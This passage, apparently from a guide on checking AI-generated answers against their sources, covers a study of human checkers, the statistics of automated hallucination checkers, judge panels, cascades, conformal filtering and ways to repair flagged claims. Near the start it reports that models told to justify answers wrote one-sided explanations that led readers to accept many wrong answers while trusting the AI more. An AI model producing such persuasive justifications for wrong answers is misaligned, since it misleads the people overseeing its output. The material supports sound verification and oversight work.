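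Participants were in three groups of 54, and each group got one kind of help. One group got the full article, another got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a standard word-based search, and the third got an explanation written by a model.

The first three rows of the table give the published results. The other rows are calculated from those results by treating each person as a checker with a keep rate and a catch rate.

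| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Keep rate (correct answers accepted) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Catch rate (wrong answers rejected) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |

The calculation works because accuracy and acceptance both include the correct answers that people accepted. If k is the keep rate and c is the catch rate, then

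accuracy = 0.7k + 0.3c

acceptance = 0.7k + 0.3(1 − c)

Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives c = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group, c is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.40.

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Checking with explanations took little more than half as long as checking with the full article and apparently lowered overall accuracy by a few points at most. But overall accuracy understates how many errors the explanation group missed, because 70 of every 100 answers were correct and someone who accepted everything would have scored 70%. The group accepted nearly all the correct answers, which made up for most of the errors it missed. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, was about 69% for this group and 82% for each of the other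 two.

The explanation group did worse, but all three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. The explanation group also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group and 4.3 in the passage group.

Much of this is probably due to how the researchers produced the explanations. They told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was incorrect instead. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Given the Harwood claim that nobody fell, a model with these instructions might write that staff supervised every session and kept participants safe, while a reader with the passage would see that eleven people fell.

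The result therefore applies to one-sided explanations, and a model that had to judge whether the passage supported the claim might mislead people less. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that argue both for and against an answer, which have shown promise in earlier studies. In ordinary use, asking a chatbot why its answer is right encourages a one-sided explanation, so it is safer to ask for the sentences in the source that bear on the claim.

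The differences between the groups also depended on the type of answer. For the location and the technology, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. A reader needs only one sentence to find out that a study took place in Scotland rather than Alberta. The groups differed on the other three questions, whose answers were lists or summaries. For example, one correct answer combined a fall in attacks on nests from 53% to 22% with a 130% rise in the number of chicks per hen. On these questions, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, who accepted far more of the answers. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs confirming.

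People with passages instead rejected too many answers, especially longer ones. Irons and colleagues suspect that the three paragraphs sometimes lacked part of the evidence, and that people rejected whatever they couldn't confirm. This error is safer, but it can waste time or lead someone to discard a correct answer.

These volunteers had no stake in the animals or the data. Professionals who know the material might be harder to persuade and might find the relevant part of a full document faster. Errors were also far more common than in many real systems, and people who rarely see errors may become less careful. The catch rates are therefore more useful for comparing the three kinds of help than for predicting how many errors a hospital's staff would find.

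A retrieved passage should be enough to check a single fact, such as the number of people in the Harwood trial. A reader judging a summary of the trial's benefits and risks should open the full report, because a search for passages about stair-climbing may not return the sentence about falls.

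## Combining the checks and deciding whether to act

A checker passes or flags each claim, and the reader must then decide which claims to use. That decision should depend on how likely a passed or flagged claim is to be unsupported, how much harm using an unsupported claim could do, and how much time or money another check would take.

### What a pass or a flag means

Let b be the base rate, k the keep rate and c the catch rate. The claims that pass include supported ones, which make up (1 − b)k of all claims, and unsupported ones that the checker missed, which make up b(1 − c). Bayes' rule gives the chance that a passed claim is unsupported:

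P(unsupported | pass) = b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)k]

For a flagged claim, the chance is

P(unsupported | flag) = bc / [bc + (1 − b)(1 − k)]

The table applies both formulas to the fast checker, using the rates that Hobbs and Hinson published for two of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact.

| | RAGTruth | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 7.8% | 19.7% |
| Keep rate | 92.7% | 70.1% |
| Catch rate | 78.9% | 51.3% |
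| Chance that a passed claim is unsupported | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Chance that a flagged claim is unsupported | 48% | 30% |

On RAGTruth, the checker passed about 14,000 supported claims and 268 unsupported ones, so a pass is strong evidence of support. Only about half of its flags were correct, so a flag is a reason to check the claim rather than reject it. On ExpertQA, neither a pass nor a flag much changes the odds that a claim is supported, so a reader would learn little from running the checker on similar material. However, wrong labels in the dataset probably make the checker look worse than it is.

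Both chances depend on the base rate, so a reader should use one measured on similar material.

Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can differ greatly in how reliable their passes and flags are. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested several models on 2,675 whole answers from RAGTruth, 35% of which contained unsupported content. Perplexity's decision model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. But Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the answers with unsupported content and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. By Bayes' rule, an answer that passed had a 15% chance of containing unsupported content with Perplexity's model and a 4% chance with GPT-6 Sol. Flags were correct 92% of the time for Perplexity's model and 64% for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol is therefore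 the better choice for someone who will act on every answer that passes, while Perplexity's model is better for someone who will delete every answer that is flagged.

Acting on an answer usually means relying on several claims. If ten claims pass and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are supported is about 83% (0.981¹⁰) at the RAGTruth rates and about 21% at the ExpertQA rates.

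Errors within an answer are probably not independent, because the claims often come from the same passage. A model that confuses the two Harwood groups once may get every comparison between them wrong, and a checker that misreads the passage may pass all of those claims. For the same overall error rate, more answers contain no errors when errors cluster. At the RAGTruth rates, the chance that all ten claims are supported could be as high as 98% if errors always occurred together. Because errors cluster, a reader who finds one should also recheck the claims that passed.

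### When another check is worth its cost

A further check is worth making when

chance of error × loss from the error × share of such errors the check would catch > cost of the check

Whether to compare a passed claim with the source by eye depends on how much acting on it would cost if it were wrong. In the CSIRO experiment, people given passages took 33 seconds per correct judgement, which costs $0.275 at $30 an hour. If the claim has a 1.9% chance of being wrong and the reader would catch an assumed 80% of errors, the break-even loss is 0.275 / (0.019 × 0.8), or about $18. The check isn't worth the time if the loss would be smaller than that.

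This simple rule makes checking look better than it is, for two reasons. An unsupported claim may still be true, in which case acting on it does no harm. The reader may also reject a supported claim and lose the benefit of using it. A fuller rule is to check when

p × f × s × L > cost + (1 − p) × w × V

Here p is the chance that the claim is unsupported, f is the share of unsupported claims that are false, s is the share of unsupported claims the check would catch, and L is the loss from acting on a false claim. The share of supported claims the check would wrongly reject is w, and V is the value of using a supported claim. For simplicity, the rule assigns no value to an unsupported claim that is true.

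If half of unsupported claims are false, the break-even loss doubles to about $37. If a supported claim is also worth $5 to the reader and the check wrongly rejects 16% of supported claims, roughly the rate for people given passages in the same experiment, the break-even loss rises to about $140. Most of that increase comes from rejecting supported claims, so a careless check can do more harm than good.

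Another option is to discard the claim without checking it, which makes sense when the expected loss from errors the check would miss is larger than the expected benefit of using the claim. The table uses the same assumptions for all four cases.

| Verdict so far | Use without checking if the loss is below | Check if the loss is between | Discard if the loss is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, RAGTruth rates | $140 | $140 and $2,000 | $2,000 |
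| Passed, ExpertQA rates | $16 | $16 and $230 | $230 |
| Flagged, ExpertQA rates | $7 | $7 and $90 | $90 |
| Flagged, RAGTruth rates | $4 | $4 and $40 | $40 |

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumptions, but the pattern is more general. A flagged claim is worth checking even when little is at stake, because there is a good chance of finding an error and also a good chance of keeping a sound claim that would otherwise be discarded. When a lot is at stake, a 33-second check isn't enough for any claim, and the reader needs either a more thorough check or a decision that doesn't depend on the claim.

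A supported claim can also be false because its source is wrong. Suppose this is true of 1% of supported claims. At the RAGTruth rates, a passed claim then has about a 0.9% chance of being unsupported and false, and about a 1% chance of being supported and false. Comparing the claim with the same passage again can reduce only the first risk. To reduce the second, the reader has to look for a correction, a newer version or an independent source.

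### Why a second checker adds less than the first

If the further check is another program, the relevant catch rate is the share of the first checker's missed errors that it would catch. That share is probably lower than its published catch rate, because the missed errors tend to be the hard ones.

In Do Rosario and Atef's comparison of Jev and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Astra caught 86% of all the unsupported claims but only 48% (22 of 46) of those that Jev had passed. A second check can still be worthwhile, since it costs only about 0.9 cents per claim. If a claim that Jev passed has a 1.9% chance of being unsupported, the check pays for itself once a missed error costs about $1, before counting the supported claims that it wrongly rejects.

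Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one text entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If m is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, then

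effective votes = m / (1 + (m − 1)φ)

The nine judges had a measured correlation of 0.391, so they counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. With no correlation, they would have counted as nine. At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than 2.6.

The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of texts, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so the judges should do better on ordinary claims. But people are most likely to want a second opinion on borderline claims.

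Choosing judges that make different mistakes helps a little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) examined every panel of five or seven judges from a pool of 32. It improved on panels of the most accurate judges by replacing two members with judges that were less accurate but less similar to the rest, which raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

Before relying on a panel, a developer can also test whether it is likely to beat its best member. RAIM, the panel of ten small judges, predicts this from the judges' own outputs, according to Hobbs and Hinson. RAIM was much cheaper than a leading model but less accurate, so a panel of this kind looks more useful for saving money than for improving on the best available checker.

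### Sending only the doubtful claims to a larger model

In a cascade, a cheap checker checks every claim, and a more expensive one checks only the claims for which the first checker's confidence falls below a threshold. In a simulated cascade of Jev and GPT-6 Astra, Do Rosario and Atef chose the threshold on one set of claims and measured the result on another.

| Set-up | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
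|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade, 30% of claims sent on | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Perfect choice of claims to send on | 82.9% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

The cascade cost a third as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, and the test detected no difference in their balanced accuracy. But sending a similar share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random cost $2.81 and had a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, which was also indistinguishable from GPT-6 Astra's. The saving therefore came from using the larger model less, and the test didn't show that choosing which claims to send by Jev's confidence was any better than choosing at random. The last row shows how much a better signal could help, assuming a cascade that sends on exactly the claims Jev gets wrong.

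Whether the cascade's saving is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does. At RAGTruth's base rate, about 78 of every 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the cascade would miss about four more of them than GPT-6 Astra alone. The cascade saves $6 per 1,000 claims, so using GPT-6 Astra for everything is better if each missed error costs more than about $1.50. That calculation leaves out supported claims that are wrongly flagged. GPT-6 Astra flagged 27% of supported claims, compared with 18% for Jev.

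A cascade works better when its models make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues built theirs entirely from decision models, with the most accurate one first. On RAGTruth, sending the first model's least confident verdicts to a second model raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, slightly above GPT-6 Sol's, at a few percent of the cost. A majority vote among three decision models did worse than the best of them alone because the two weaker models could outvote it, whereas the cascade used a weaker model only when the best one had low confidence. The gain was almost zero for finding violated instructions and zero for finding contradictions within a text.

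Confident mistakes are harder to correct by sending verdicts to a larger judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where judges graded work against written criteria, the larger judge repeated between 80.5% and 92.8% of the errors in Jev's most confident verdicts. A cascade keeps those verdicts, but sending them on would have corrected few of the errors. A confident pass is therefore not a good reason to skip checking a claim on which an important decision depends.

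### Dropping claims to meet a stated error rate

Conformal filtering removes claims from an answer until the chance that any unsupported claim remains is below a chosen limit. It needs a set of past answers with labelled claims, called the calibration set. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, describe the procedure:

1. Split each of the n calibration answers into claims, and have a checker score every claim.
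2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove all its unsupported claims.
3. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate to be allowed.
4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above that threshold.

The invented checker scores for the Harwood answer are 0.96 for the claim about participants, 0.55 for stair-climbing, 0.03 for the national recommendation and 0.01 for falls. The lowest threshold that works for this answer is 0.03 if a labeller accepts the stair-climbing claim and 0.55 otherwise. With 99 calibration answers and an allowed error rate of 10%, the procedure would choose the 90th lowest of their thresholds.

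The result is a guarantee that, on average over repeated use, at least 90% of new answers will contain no unsupported claims after filtering. It assumes that the labels are right and that the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, which roughly means that both come from the same mix of questions. A filter calibrated on questions about drug doses carries no guarantee for questions about knee surgery. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed when the questions changed or when distracting material was added.

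Meeting the guarantee can require deleting nearly all the claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on three sets of questions with two small models, using a system that searched up to three times per question. Without filtering, 55.6–76.0% of answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, 95.8–97.2% were. But only 4.4–31.1% of claims survived, and 9.7–51.4% of answers had any claims left.

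An empty answer counts as fully supported, so the 95% figure is misleading for someone reading the non-empty answers. In the worst case, only 9.7% of answers weren't empty. At least 2.8% of all answers still contained an unsupported claim, and an empty answer can't contain one, so more than a quarter of the non-empty answers had an unsupported claim.

Part of the loss comes from the small calibration sets, which had 30 answers each. With a 95% target, the position in step 3 is 31 × 0.95, rounded up to 30, so the threshold is the highest of the 30, and one difficult answer can set it for all future ones. The scores were also crude. They measured how similar a claim was to a retrieved document and how similar that document was to the question, so "Nobody fell during the sessions" could score highly against a passage reporting eleven falls. A better checker and a few hundred labelled answers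 should preserve more claims, but filtering can't add a fact that the answer left out.

### What to do with a flagged claim

When a check raises a flag, the reader or the developer of an automatic system has several options. The table shows how they apply to the two Harwood claims that the passage doesn't support.

| Action | Harwood example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove "Nobody fell during the sessions" | The reader never learns that people fell |
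| Replace with source text | "Eleven people fell during exercise sessions" | The program may pick an irrelevant sentence |
| Rewrite | "Falls occurred during the sessions, affecting eleven people" | The new wording may contain a new error |
| Search again | Look for a national guideline | A weak source may eventually pass the check |
| Ask a person | Ask a physiotherapist whether a guideline exists | It takes time, and the person may be wrong |
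| Decline to answer | "The sources don't show whether it is recommended" | A true and useful claim may be lost |

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared deleting, replacing and rewriting unsupported claims in answers from RAGTruth. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. A program split these into 7,926 claims, and a language model judged 3,014 of them unsupported. They then repaired every answer in three ways. The first version deleted all the unsupported claims. The second replaced each one with text from the source where possible and otherwise deleted it. The third tried to rewrite each claim, then to replace it if rewriting failed, and deleted it if both failed. Replacements and rewrites had to pass a second check.

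Other language models then judged whether the repaired answers still contained unsupported content. The table gives the verdicts of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Version | Claims remaining | Answers judged to have unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace, otherwise delete | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite, otherwise replace or delete | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Deletion removed the most unsupported content and also the most text. Two other judges put the versions in the same order, but they disagreed widely about the size of the improvement, which ranged from 4 to 39 percentage points for deletion. All three judges also flagged unsupported content in most of the answers that human annotators had considered clean, so the order is much more trustworthy than the percentages.

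The repairs also changed good answers. Of the 916 flagged answers, 176 were clean according to the human annotations, and the system edited 83.5% of these. That was about 8% of all the clean answers in the test, because the detector had correctly left the other 1,581 alone. The system edited so many of the flagged clean answers because the model that checked the claims was right about only 40% of those it marked as unsupported, counting only claims that could be matched to the annotations. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer it edited.

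When the program replaced an unsupported claim with a sentence from the source, the new sentence was sometimes about something else. In a restaurant description, it replaced a claim about the ambiance with a sentence about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". Rewriting was better at keeping the supported part of a partly supported claim. One sentence gave an unsupported arrest date and a supported maximum prison term, and the rewrite kept only the prison term. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether readers found the repaired answers more useful.

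Fox and colleagues found that model-based judges are poor at detecting omissions, so the reader should look up the same point in the source before deleting a flagged claim.

Searching again makes the most sense when the passage omits the claim rather than contradicts it. Kamthan's system searches again when its confidence is low, up to a fixed number of searches. Since retrieved passages can raise a model's confidence in wrong answers, it would be safer to keep searching until a passage supports the claim.

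The number of searches for a supporting passage needs a limit. A checker that catches 78.9% of unsupported claims passes about one in five. If the system tried five passages for an unsupported claim and the checker's errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass would be 1 − 0.789⁵, or about 69%. Repeatedly rewriting a claim until it passes carries the same risk.

Asking a person is worthwhile when the claim matters and the person has knowledge or records that the system lacks. Someone who reads only the passage the checker read may make the same mistake. If nobody can find support for a claim that the decision depends on, the system can only decline to answer that part of the question and state what is missing.

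### Low, middle and high stakes

How much checking the Harwood answer needs depends on who wants to use it. Suppose someone is just curious because a friend is about to have a knee replaced. An error would cost almost nothing, so a quick procedure is enough:

1. Run a checker on the separate claims, or compare them with the passage by eye.
2. Use the claims that pass.
3. Correct the flagged claims from the passage if this takes a few seconds, and otherwise leave them out.

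The number of participants passes the checks. The reader corrects the number of people in the claim about falls to eleven, drops the national recommendation, and replaces the stair-climbing claim with the passage's figures for the two groups. The corrected answer is a fair summary of the passage, although the passage itself may be wrong.

Now suppose a healthy patient is deciding whether to spend $400 on supervised sessions. At that price, it is worth spending several minutes on the claims that could change the decision:

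1. Open the source, confirm that it is the cited trial, and look for a correction or a newer version.
2. Compare the claims about stair-climbing and falls with the source by eye, even if a checker has passed them.
3. Search once for a national guideline, and ignore the claim about a recommendation if none turns up.
4. List what the decision needs that the answer doesn't contain, such as the result of exercising at home without supervision.

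The first step matters most if it finds the corrected report described earlier, with its two-point benefit and fourteen falls. The trial then gives the patient little reason to pay for the sessions, and the patient could usefully ask the surgeon about the corrected results.

Finally, suppose a hospital is considering the programme for frail patients, for whom a fall could mean another operation. No pass from a checker is enough for a decision of this size, and the hospital should work from the sources instead of the answer:

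1. Have two people read the full corrected report separately and write down the benefits, the harms and the kind of patients in the trial before they compare notes.
2. Look for other trials and for guidelines, and check that they don't all rely on the same data.
3. Use the model's answer only as a list of points to verify, and check every claim that goes into the decision.
4. Ask a specialist whether the results apply to frail patients and whether the difference could be due to chance.
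5. If an essential point still has no support, postpone the decision or make one that doesn't depend on it.

The hospital would find the same small benefit, and possibly no evidence about frail patients. It could reasonably wait for better evidence before starting the programme, or run its own small trial and monitor patients closely for falls.
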